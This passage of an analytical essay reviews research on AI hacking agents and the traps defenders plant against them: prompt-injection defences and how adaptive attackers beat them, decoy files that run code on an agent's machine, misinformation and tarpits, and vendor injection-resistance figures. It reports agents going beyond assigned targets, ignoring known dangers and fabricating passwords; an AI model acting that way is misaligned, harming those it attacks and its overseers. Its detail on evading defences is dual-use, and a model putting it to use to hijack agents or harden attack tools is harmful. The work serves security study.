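Some defences check the commands an agent proposes rather than what it has read. Task Shield, one of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested, uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's task. MELON, another they tested, runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and compares the actions. If the agent takes the same action without knowing its task, the outside text probably caused it.

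Ordinary code can do some of this checking too. An operator might use it to block workers from contacting any address outside the target's network, or from opening a connection that gives someone else a shell. Injected instructions can't override rules enforced this way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which models had to keep secrets from a persistent automated attacker. The only one that held used ordinary code to filter the model's answers.

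Checks of this kind should stop many attempts to take over the operator's machine, including some that no filter recognised. They would do less against Heckel's fake exploit. Downloading and running attack code is a normal part of the job, so a model that checks whether the action serves the task will probably approve it. A rule limiting which addresses the agent can contact fails if the defender hosts the script inside the target's own network.

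Traps that delay an agent get past the checks even more easily. An agent in Mantis's tarpit opens one promising folder after another, which is what its operator wants it to do. Wang and colleagues found that the defences they tested could confirm that an action was allowed but not that the reasoning behind it was sound. They also noted that none of the 41 published defences they reviewed protects availability, meaning none is designed to keep an agent out of endless loops.

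Still, an operator can limit delay without research on prompt injection. A cap on steps or spending ends a loop, and a limit on the length of replies, like HackingBuddyGPT's, keeps the bill down. The "fake win" needs a different remedy because it only claims that the job is done, which leaves no command to check. The operator's system has to test the result itself. It can easily test a stolen password by logging in with it, but stolen documents are hard to test because forgeries may look genuine.

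Checks by a second model add the most overhead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, runs with Task Shield took 3.11 times as long as unprotected ones. Runs with MELON took 1.92 times as long and used 2.13 times as many input tokens. If MELON's token ratio carried over to the intrusion in which CrowdStrike counted 1.4 billion input tokens, the check would add about 1.6 billion. This is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from short tasks for an office-style agent.

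The delay probably matters little to operators. If the five-minute theft that Microsoft described took three times as long, it would still be over in about 15 minutes, faster than most human responders. The extra tokens matter more to operators who chose a cheap model because their budgets were small.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

An operator who picks a well-trained model gets protection without building anything. The training teaches the model to put the developer's and user's instructions first and any instructions inside retrieved text last. PromptArmor describes three versions of this training. The "instruction hierarchy" assigns priority levels to the different sources of instructions. StruQ trains the model on examples that contain injections, so that it learns to carry on with the original task. SecAlign shows the model a good answer and a hijacked answer to the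 same prompt, and trains it to prefer the good one.

This should stop agents from obeying plain orders from the target, and recent evidence suggests that it does. Pasquini and colleagues write that developers increasingly train models, and build the frameworks around them, to resist injection. The generic injection failed in their test, which is consistent with this, but the test doesn't separate the effect of training from that of better reasoning in general.

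Ranking instructions only helps when they conflict, though. A false version number doesn't conflict with anything the operator said, and neither does an offer to help with the break-in. The plausible emails that fooled SecAlign in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests worked for a similar reason.

Training a model to resist injection costs the operator nothing per run, but it narrows the choice of model. The PromptArmor paper left SecAlign out of its comparison because SecAlign did poorly on ordinary tasks even without an attack. The paper blamed SecAlign's weakened ability to follow instructions, which a hacking agent needs as much as an assistant does. The operator also wants a model that is cheap and doesn't refuse to hack. The provider that trains hardest against injection may also be the one that blocks hacking most strictly, and in Heckel's experiment the two models that anyone could download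 were the ones that ignored the warning. That experiment dates from 2024, and the newer test by Pasquini and colleagues included DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer also makes the cheap Flash models that operators favour.

### Why a fixed plan suits an office assistant better

The measures so far all let the target's text influence the agent's next step and try to keep that influence harmless. "Plan-then-execute", a stricter design explained in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), removes most of that influence. The agent writes its entire plan before it reads anything from outside, and the system then holds the plan fixed, so an instruction in a tool's reply can't add or reorder steps.

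Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's appointments to the boss. The request alone is enough for the assistant to plan its steps, which are to read the calendar, write the email and send it. If the assistant keeps to that plan, an injection in a calendar entry can't make it delete files. The injection can still change what the email says, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, so the protection is partial even here.

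A hacking agent can't write such a plan. In the bakery example, the planner didn't know which weakness to look up until the server had revealed its version number, and the next step would depend on the result of trying that weakness. An operator could fix a vague plan in advance, such as "identify the software, find a weakness, exploit it", but what each step means in practice would still depend on the target's replies, and the defender can steer the agent through them. Fixing a precise list of attacks instead would turn the agent into a conventional scanner.

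Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. They tested three of the other seven. Task Shield and MELON added a lot of running time. Progent was fast, but mainly because it refused so much. Agents using it completed fewer than three in ten tasks when no attack was under way.

A middle course, which Heckel foresaw in 2024, is to use scripts for the early scanning and break-in and the model only afterwards. The model then never reads traps placed at the point of entry. Heckel also expected each stage of processing between the scan and the model to make a trap less likely to work. For example, a script that passes on only a list of open ports and software versions leaves little room for injected instructions. He expected general progress against prompt injection to weaken the simpler traps as well.

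But the defender still writes the text in the version field, and Heckel's planted texts reached the agent through that field. The script would need to reject anything that doesn't look like a version number, so it would also drop unusual but genuine replies. Making sense of those replies is the main reason to use a language model. Losing them hardly matters to an operator who sweeps thousands of networks for a few common weaknesses, but it matters much more to one who wants to get into a particular company.

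### A layered defence for a hacking agent

Most of these measures come from work on assistants. The best-documented attempt to fit them to a hacking agent is the August 2025 paper by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning. After they had hijacked CAI, they added four layers of protection:

1. The agent's commands run in a disposable container, so that a hijacked agent has less to damage.
2. A filter searches web replies for known injection patterns. If it finds one, the agent gets an error in place of the page. Everything else arrives with a label that marks it as data.
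3. A rule stops the agent from saving scripts that decode a hidden command and run it.
4. Pattern rules and a model inspect whatever comes in, and another set of rules blocks outgoing web requests that carry an embedded shell command.

The attack had 14 variants, each tested ten times. Without the protective layers, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. The plainest instructions worked in 20 out of 20 runs, while instructions disguised as code comments worked in seven out of ten. With the layers in place, no attempts succeeded. The layers added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds and raised processor load from 23.4% to 25.1%.

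This is the strongest single result for the view that hardening works, and the defense added only 12 milliseconds of delay. A call to a language model normally takes far longer, so the defense must have relied mostly on pattern rules.

The team tested the layers on the same 14 variants it had built before writing the rules, and one rule looks for a phrase from the team's own attacks. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the layers would handle text the team hadn't thought of. CAI also had guardrails before this work, and every variant got past them at first. The team calls its protection fragile and expects each new model capability to open ways around it.

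Every variant was also meant to make the agent run a command or give up information from the tester's machine. None was meant to waste the agent's time, convince it that it had already won or feed it a false version number, and none of the four layers targets those tactics. The layers also have drawbacks that the paper doesn't measure. A tester looking for servers that run commands hidden in web requests has to send such requests, and the fourth layer blocks them. The paper claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1% but describes no test on ordinary pages to support it.

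Few others seem to have copied the approach. A year later, T Y and Nath still gave CAI itself their highest rating for exposure to injection, without mentioning the guardrails.

The container may be the layer that lasts longest, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a trap. *AgentTrap* (2026), a decoy system that adapts its replies to the agent's actions, was tested on eight hacking agents and obtained the keys to their paid model accounts in 18.8% of runs. Whether an agent resisted depended on whether its model recognised the deceptive request and whether its designers had kept such secrets out of the environment where it runs commands. An operator who moves the keys elsewhere is safe from that trick even if the model falls for it.

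Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the economics favour whoever writes the injections, because one technique can work on thousands of installations while the people protecting agents have to block every technique. When the injections are traps for hacking agents, this favours the owners of the systems under attack. But the operator of those agents can tolerate some being hijacked, and so doesn't have to block everything. And a rule that one person writes for a shared framework can protect everyone who downloads the next version.

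The second layer replaces a suspicious page with an error, so a defender could make a genuine page unreadable to the agent by copying a well-known injection onto it. The injection would no longer hijack the hardened agent, but it would keep the agent away from the real service. The agent's operator could fix this by removing only the suspicious passage, as PromptArmor does, but would have to pay for a second model large enough to do so reliably.

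## The case for traps that contain no instructions

Even perfectly separating data from instructions wouldn't protect an agent from the bakery's false version number, because the agent is supposed to read that number and use it. People who hold the third view therefore want defenders to rely on false facts, tasks that waste the agent's effort, and unsafe files. They expect planted commands to fail more and more often.

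Planting a false fact gives the defender less control than planting an instruction. Mantis could try to make an agent run a particular command, but a defender who plants a false fact has to guess what the agent will do with it.

### Fifteen ways to mislead an agent

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes six strategies for defending against AI hacking agents, divided into 15 techniques. By the researchers' count, 11 of the techniques work by misinformation and only one needs prompt injection. The other three are a refusal trigger and two tricks that use unusual characters or tokens that models handle badly. The researchers also released CHeaT, a free tool that plants the traps in files, web pages and service banners.

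Much of the catalogue exploits habits the team observed in 2024 models. Those models tended to believe what they read. When a model read in a log that an update had fixed every known weakness, it gave up on weaknesses it had been considering. It kept relying on the claim in later steps, even when it had found the entry somewhere irrelevant. The models also preferred famous weaknesses, probably because these appear so often in their training data. A version number from a notoriously flawed release could therefore draw an agent into attacks that had no chance of working.

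PentestGPT also tended to follow one trail to its end before starting another. When the team gave it a file server with 250 nested folders, it consistently reached the bottom in 20 trials. Loops worked for a similar reason. The team planted three files, each of which named the next as the place to find a password. GPT-4o identified the loop but repeated it, reasoning that it must have missed something. After three circuits it began referring to hidden files that didn't exist, and after eight it invented passwords.

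Overloading the agent also helped. A command that listed more than 2,000 files slowed every later step 60-fold, because PentestGPT kept the list in its history. In another test, the agent's to-do list began with one obviously valuable task, logging in with a verified password. After the team added about 60 pointless tasks, the agent chose the login only about 20% of the time.

For the main test, the team wrote 249 traps and put each one in 17 kinds of text that an intruder might read, which made 4,233 altered texts. Three attacking agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 read them. The traps worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. But the team counted a piece of misinformation as a success once the agent had copied it into its summary of findings. An agent can write down a false fact and still break in, so these percentages don't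 measure how often the traps prevented a break-in.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then reworded the traps as prompt injections. This helped a few of them, such as the refusal trigger, but mostly lowered the success rate, because the model or its provider often recognised the manipulation. They concluded that prompt injection may not be reliable in the long run.

They also ran something close to a direct test of the third view. They tried their strongest traps on GPT-4o with and without two protections an operator might add. The share of injected traps that worked was 70% with no protection, 61% with delimiters around outside text and 56% with a reminder in the instructions. Four of the techniques also had versions without injection wording, which averaged 64% with no protection, 62% with delimiters and 65% with the reminder.

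The averages hide some large changes. With delimiters added, the success rate of flooding the agent with false leads rose from 83% to 100%, while that of slowing the model with huge files fell from 69% to 53%. The paper's overall figures for traps without instructions rise from 63% to 70%, but a simple average of its separate results doesn't reproduce that increase. These results don't establish that delimiters make false facts more effective. The protections did reduce the success of planted commands, but they made little difference to the other traps.

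CHeaT's most quoted result is that it protected 11 out of 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without traps and three times with ten traps. It got into seven of the machines without traps and none with them, so the other four didn't need protecting from this agent. The experiment is good evidence that ten well-chosen traps would have stopped an ordinary agent of 2024.

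### When the operator knows about the traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also took the operator's role and gave GPT-4o various kinds of help in recognising their traps, including a trained filter and extra training for the model itself. This help was based on 2,000 examples, half of them clean. They tested it on reworded versions of the same examples, which should have favoured the operator. The table shows how many traps still worked and how much clean text the agent wrongly treated as a trap.

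| What the operator did | Traps that still worked | Clean text wrongly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | – |
| Showed the agent excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Described the traps in the agent's instructions | 1% | 94% |
| Added a trained filter (the stronger of two) | 5% | 66% |
| Retrained the model on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Took a majority vote of all the detectors | 14% | 25% |

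The agents that avoided nearly every trap did so by ignoring most of what they read. An agent that ignores 94% of genuine information won't break into much. The majority vote is the closest to something an operator would use. The team replies that an agent which falls for 14% of traps has a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten. That calculation assumes the traps are independent, but an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise the next, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

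The false alarms may also matter less than the team suggests. An agent that ignores a quarter of its genuine leads still has the rest, and it needs only one good lead. The team tested the hardened agents on sample texts, not against the 11 machines, so nobody knows how many machines they would have broken into. The trade-off also varied by model. When Llama 3.1 could consult the paper, it wrongly avoided only 1.6% of clean text, but about half of the traps still worked.

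The informed agents in Cordeiro and colleagues' test did much better, but they were judging whole decoy programs whose giveaways had been published. A single false line in a real log gives an agent much less to check.

### Nine traps against the models of 2026

GPT-4o's behavior is weak evidence of whether such traps work now. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers seven newer models: GPT-5.6 Cyber, Astra, Opus, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Tracebit sells decoys and is already building these techniques into its products, and it admits to being "naturally biased".

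Each agent had two hours to do the same task, starting with a weak account in an imitation company's Amazon cloud environment. Tracebit defined nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining higher privileges. Every environment, including the baseline, contained ordinary decoys. Tracebit then added nine techniques, one at a time and finally all together. It did about ten runs for each combination of model and technique, 773 in total.

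In its July study, Tracebit planted strings that made models refuse to continue. Most of the October techniques instead use false information or pointless work. One decoy is encrypted material that the agent can crack, but doing so takes time. Another is a recovery service that responds slowly and makes the agent retry. The Grandstanding technique, however, is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions. This is closer to an injected request than to a false fact, so the combined results don't test only instruction-free traps.

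| Measure | Ordinary decoys only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives per run, on average | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The 23-fold rise in cost per objective is less dramatic than it looks. Spending on a run rose between 1.6 and 3.9 times, depending on the model, and most of the increase arises because the agents reached about a tenth as many objectives. Neither increase would deter every operator. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found one large campaign in which stolen keys paid for the models used to find more keys, so the operator did not bear that cost. Tracebit puts more weight on stopping attackers than on exhausting them, because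 some have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once.

The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs and in none of 40 runs with all nine techniques. Opus still succeeded in three runs out of ten, GLM in two and Astra in eight. With the traps in place, Astra took 81 minutes per run instead of 9, spent $21.77 instead of $5.55, and reached 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. But that would be little help to a defender who needs to keep Astra out. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

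If Tracebit's results for DeepSeek also hold for the cheap Flash models that ARTEX operators favour, the traps would work best against the agents that defenders are most likely to face.

The most effective single technique was a fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries, Tracebit's word for decoys. With this document alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in only two of 40 runs. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. Because the trap exploits an agent's caution about decoys, an operator who tells an agent to beware of them may well make the fake report more convincing.

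The same report backfired with Astra, which reached its first objective sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a longer version of the study, mentions this without explaining it. One plausible reason is that a list of real targets is still useful to an agent that doesn't believe the labels. A defender who plants such a report is relying on the agent to believe them, and is worse off if it doesn't.

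The encrypted material delayed GLM but didn't stop it. GLM took 31.2 minutes on average to reach its first objective, compared with 4.0 minutes in the baseline, and it reached it in all ten runs either way. That delay could decide the outcome for a company whose staff can respond within half an hour, but it wouldn't matter for one that reads its alerts the next morning.

In one run, GLM also recognised that one of the decoys, a fake interface with 825 pages assembled from the same six fragments, was effectively endless. Elsewhere it remarked that the "treadmill MUST end somewhere". An agent that recognises a decoy has still lost the time it already spent there.

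The average time to a first objective can mislead in a test like this because it leaves out runs that never reached one. Tracebit points out that six of GPT-5.6 Cyber's ten runs failed altogether against a technique it calls parser pressure, and that the model's average time excludes all six. The share of runs that succeeded within five minutes is a fairer comparison because it includes every run.

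The traps will probably also work less well elsewhere than in the test because of how Tracebit develops them. According to Tracebit's description of its test range, an engineer builds a prototype, tests it against an agent in the range, and then tunes it, drops it or puts it into the product. The traps that survive have already worked in this kind of environment against this kind of agent. A real defender could tune traps the same way, but would first have to build a convincing copy of its own systems, which is difficult. While Tracebit was building its range, agents spotted that the cloud was fake and found footholds that earlier agents had left behind. Some also completed attacks that the scoring software missed.

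Tracebit left out runs that ended in refusals, provider blocks or technical failures rather than counting them as wins for the defence. This probably makes the results more conservative.

AgentSnare found a small effect, but it measured that effect as a share of an agent's steps, so its finding is compatible with these results. A trap can stop an attack while affecting very few steps if the agent reads one false report, believes it and quits.

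### Files that attack the agent's own machine

NebuSec's ArtexPot is more aggressive. Its decoys offer the agent a file or program that lets the defender run code on the agent's machine. None of the working traps gives the model instructions. In *ARTEX Honeypots* (2026), the security engineer Marc David sorts the seven decoys by what goes wrong.

- **A trusted tool has a flaw.** One decoy is a website that seems to have left its source code exposed. Agents fetch such code with a standard program, and NebuSec had found an unknown flaw in that program. The trap worked in all six runs, once within 27 seconds. NebuSec has reported the flaw to the program's maintainer.
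- **Opening the file is enough.** Three decoys use data formats that can run code as soon as ordinary software loads them. In one, the readable source code looks harmless but the compiled version beside it does something else.
- **The agent takes a known risk.** Three decoys offer working credentials, but only through a helper program that the target supplies. According to NebuSec, the agents recognised the danger and ran the program anyway, because the reward was real.

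NebuSec tested the first six decoys on an unmodified copy of ARTEX 0.3.15. It ran each decoy three times with a DeepSeek model and three times with GPT-5.6, each time in a fresh container. A run counted as a success only if it opened a connection back to NebuSec and NebuSec then ran four test programs written after the connection opened, one of them 1.5 megabytes. The decoys worked in 33 of 36 runs, mostly in under three minutes. They worked in all 18 DeepSeek runs and 15 of the 18 GPT-5.6 runs, a difference small enough to be chance.

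NebuSec built the seventh decoy from what it had learned in those runs. The decoy imitates a software kit for signing requests to a company's internal systems. The first version contained hidden code and worked four times out of four. NebuSec then removed the hidden code and left only a deliberate weakness, which NebuSec exploited once the agent was using the kit. This version also worked all four times. NebuSec watched each run for six to ten minutes, and no agent noticed anything wrong in that time, according to @IT.

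By contrast, direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts, and command injection failed in all 17. Command injection hides a system command inside data so that the agent's shell might run it by accident.

Prompt injection may still work against ARTEX, even though it failed in all eight runs. If it worked 37% of the time, it would still fail eight times in a row about one time in 40, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 37%. For command injection the upper end is about 20%. The interval for the unsafe files is 78% to 98%, far above both. The intervals assume independent runs, but NebuSec repeated a handful of decoys on one version of one framework. It had also studied that version closely to find where data from a target enters the agent's environment, and a decoy built without that knowledge might do much worse.

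The agents' warnings didn't help much either. In one case a worker recorded a warning that a file was dangerous, but another worker opened it anyway because ARTEX's workers can't alert each other in real time. Some agents reported the break-in on their own machine as a weakness in the target.

NebuSec put ArtexPot on its public website on 15 November 2026. On 30 November it recorded five verified sessions in which ArtexPot had run code on a visitor's machine. Two came from ARTEX and three from a framework NebuSec couldn't name. These are the only live results. The code ran with an ordinary user's limited rights, whereas NebuSec had full control in the laboratory. NebuSec couldn't confirm which of the visitor's actions had triggered the code, or whether it could have escaped from the container into the host computer. Still, the sessions show that the method works on at least some agents whose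 operators NebuSec didn't choose.

NebuSec designed the public version to collect basic information and disconnect. Striking back carries legal risk, and a defender who keeps an agent like ARTEX busy also can't be sure which systems it will try to reach. In six of the 36 laboratory runs, ARTEX went beyond its assigned targets. Its workers tried to log in to ARTEX's own database, and some contacted real outside websites and cloud services.

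### What a disposable sandbox would change

These traps are unusually rewarding against ARTEX because it opens files from the target in the container that holds the operator's keys. It also lacks a good way to warn a worker that a fetched file may be dangerous. Both are ordinary engineering faults that someone maintaining a copy of ARTEX could fix without any progress in AI.

If the operator adopted the disposable sandboxes that NebuSec recommends, the traps would probably still run their code about as often as before. But the defender would find only the files from one task, on a machine soon to be deleted. The defender could not reach the operator's model accounts, stolen data or records of other victims unless the code also escaped the sandbox.

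Blocking outgoing connections would provide only limited protection, because code in the sandbox could still report to a machine inside the target's own network. The defender would at least learn that an agent had fallen for the trap.

A defender who controls the sandbox could also mislead the agent with false tool results. Workers read each result from inside the sandbox where the tool ran, so the defender could in principle change it first. The false finding would then enter ARTEX's shared record and mislead the planner. The sandbox protects the operator's secrets, but it can't guarantee that tool results are true, so this could work even if the defender can no longer take over the agent's machine.

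@IT reports that NebuSec also recommends blocking contact with unapproved systems as it happens and letting one worker's warning stop all the others. The second measure would have prevented the case where one worker ignored another's alarm. But defenders could then stop the whole agent by leaving a suspicious file where a worker will find it.

### Which traps better reasoning would defeat

Training against prompt injection wouldn't have helped the agents that went down through 250 folders. They needed better judgement about what was worth their time, and models may well gain that as they become more capable in general, even if nobody trains them against traps.

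Loops and endless folders look the easiest to defeat. The evidence that something is wrong is already in the agent's context, and even GPT-4o recognized that it was going in circles, though it didn't leave. A cap on steps would force the agent to stop, so this kind of trap probably won't last against attackers who pay attention.

False claims about software come next, because an agent can often check them. If a log lists every weakness as fixed, the agent can try to exploit them anyway. The server's behaviour may suggest a different version number from the one in the footer. An agent that routinely checked such claims would get past most of CHeaT's misinformation, but it would take more steps and make more noise.

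A trap that gives an agent real work is harder to dismiss than one that gives it instructions. The encrypted material in Tracebit's test really was encrypted, and an agent can't know whether the contents are worth having until it has decrypted them. A better agent would try its other routes first, or work on several at once, which should shorten the delay without removing it.

Unsafe files work as traps for different reasons. An agent that knows which formats can run code can read them with a safer tool, but reasoning would not reveal an unknown flaw in a program that everyone trusts. The agents that ran the helper program had already reasoned correctly about the danger, and they went ahead because they valued the credentials more than the safety of their own container. That would be a sensible decision in a disposable sandbox, so isolation matters far more than intelligence in this case.

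Better reasoning helps an agent least against decoy credentials and labels, because the agent can only test a decoy password by setting off the alarm. The fake report creates the same problem in reverse by making real targets look like decoys. An operator could defeat the report with one line telling the agent to ignore all claims about decoys, but the agent would then walk into genuine decoys. ARTEX agents already seem to be walking into them, since Amazon's decoy sensors recorded their activity between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA.

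Tracebit argues that it will be very difficult to train models that are excellent attackers and don't fall for deception, because attackers have to explore and follow promising leads. This argument is convincing for decoy credentials but much less so for treadmills. Tracebit has also found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in future models' training data.

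## Whether injection defences hold when the injector adapts

Most of the measures an operator can add to an attacking agent have worked well against injections written before those measures existed. The first two views disagree about how much that matters. Those who expect the defender's advantage to last point to tests in which nearly every published defence failed against an injector who could keep trying. Those who expect hardening to win reply that a defender who plants text on a server doesn't get to keep trying.

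The tests come from work on ordinary assistants, where the injector is a criminal and the agent works for an honest user. Counter-injection reverses those roles, so the owner of a decoy benefits from the same defence failures that put the owner of an email assistant at risk.

### Twelve defences against an injector with no budget

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to beat it. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model.

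In every attack, the team tried a proposed injection on the defended model and scored the result, and the score guided the next proposal. Some proposals came from a language model trained on that model's successful attempts, and others came from a search program that used a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far. The team also used a method that reads the target model's internal values, and it ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

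The table shows how often the automated attacks worked against nine of the ten injection defences.

| Defence | Adaptive injections that worked |
|---|---|
| Labels around outside text (Spotlighting) | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text (prompt sandwiching) | above 95% |
| Training on examples of injections (StruQ) | all |
| Training to prefer the unhijacked answer (Meta SecAlign) | 96% |
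| Detectors from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor) | above 90% |
| PIGuard, another detector | 71% |
| A second run with the user's task hidden (MELON) | 95% |

Fixed injections had worked as little as 1% of the time against labels and repetition, and 2% against SecAlign. The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed, but its test measured how accurately the hijacked model did a different task.

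Many of the injections that got past the detectors didn't look like attacks. One presented the unwanted action as company policy for rescheduling meetings. Another, which got past prompt sandwiching, presented the unwanted action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Mantis's offer of the last step works in much the same way. A hacking agent may be an easier target for this trick than an office assistant, because it constantly has to complete real prerequisites, such as logging in to one service to reach another.

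The test deliberately favoured the injector. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required. They assumed large computing resources, and against detectors their search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A company with a decoy on its network has nothing like these advantages. On a selected set of scenarios, the people in the competition collectively succeeded on every one, while the search program succeeded on 69%. The collective result doesn't show what one person could do.

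The result closest to a defender's position comes from a test of the defence MELON. The search program had no information about MELON, but its injections still worked 76% of the time because it happened to find texts that triggered the action only when the user's real task was present. However, the program learned from each attempt.

Nasr and colleagues also grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Detectors may provide most of the protection an operator needs against traps that anyone can download.

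### An injector that only counts its successes

*AutoDojo* removes most of these advantages. Its injector has no access to the agent, the filter or the reasons for a failure. It receives only the number of times each text succeeded across a group of users with different requests. A language model then guesses what went wrong and revises the text, over six rounds. The same text has to work for all of those users, and a defender who doesn't know the next intruder's instructions faces roughly the same problem.

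On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's standard injections, but the rewritten ones worked in 28.0% of cases. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a trained model to strip out injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. These increases are large, but the resulting rates are still far below the 90% that an injector with no budget limit can reach.

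Newer models also resisted injections better. With PIGuard in place, the rewritten injections worked in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The standard injections worked in fewer than 10% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Pro even without a defence.

Two side experiments, both on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, suggest that working blind hurts the injector less than one might expect. The injector succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds of rewriting and only 30.8% after 12. When the researchers told it why each attempt had failed and what score the detector gave it, success fell to 23.4%. The injector had started writing texts that got past the filter but were worse at getting the agent to act.

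The most relevant result for hacking agents is probably that injections worked more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they worked in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said, though the higher figure rests on only 24 cases. An agent ordered to break into a company has to choose nearly every action based on the target's replies, so it is likely near the vulnerable end of this range.

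Some defences held up even here. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE all limit what the agent may do, and injections succeeded against them in at most 11% of cases, however vague the request. But someone running a hacking agent could hardly use them. Given a vague request, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read, which leaves the agent little ability to break in. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive value in it came from outside text, so it would presumably stop an agent from using a password it had found on the target. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five main models. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, earlier researchers had found that agents using CaMeL completed none.

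### The filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study of nine set-ups, measured how long each defence lasted. The researchers put three secrets in the standing instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the provider's safety filters off. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. It made more than 20,000 attempts in all.

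A filter on incoming messages broke in round 39. Security rules in the instructions lasted 49 rounds, delimiters 84, a stated ranking of instructions 247 and prompt sandwiching 277. At ten messages a round, the attacker needed between about 390 and 2,770 attempts. The attacker had almost no success for most of each campaign and then broke through in a single round.

The output filter, which blocks any answer containing text from the standing instructions, never leaked. The researchers conclude that ordinary code should enforce security. That is sensible advice, but the lack of recorded leaks is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Their scoring program counted a leak only if an answer contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of seven or more words from the instructions, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. If the attacker had got the model to spell a secret backwards, the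 filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have missed it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports 15,000 attempts for six runs of 5,000 each, which would total 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose testing product the paper recommends.

Hijacking an attacking agent is also a different problem from extracting a secret by chat. When the target is a secret, the filter can search for exact strings. An operator could use the same kind of check to stop an agent from sending out the keys to its paid model accounts, but matching strings can't detect that the agent is wasting time or has been given a false version number.

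One result in the paper supports hardening. With every defence except the output filter switched on, only 23 of 5,000 messages leaked anything, and their scores were too low for any of them to have included a secret. Against this attacker, simple defences that failed individually therefore lasted 500 rounds when combined. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their stronger attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

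### What developers report about their own models

An operator can also choose a resistant model. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the test has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, because its models were already close to the top score on the previous test.

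Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It also uses 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi. The two tests may use different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attempts | Test |
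|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic's card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic's card |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to injection. Gray Swan found that open-weight models, whose refusals an operator can remove, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. In Tracebit's test, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek likewise did much worse against the traps than Astra.

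OpenAI reports its figures differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fell for about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through the chat and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are placed in material an agent reads. For GPT-6 Sol in October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that work out at 0.01% and 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same test both times, the failure rate on indirect attacks, which include all counter-injection, fell by about a quarter.

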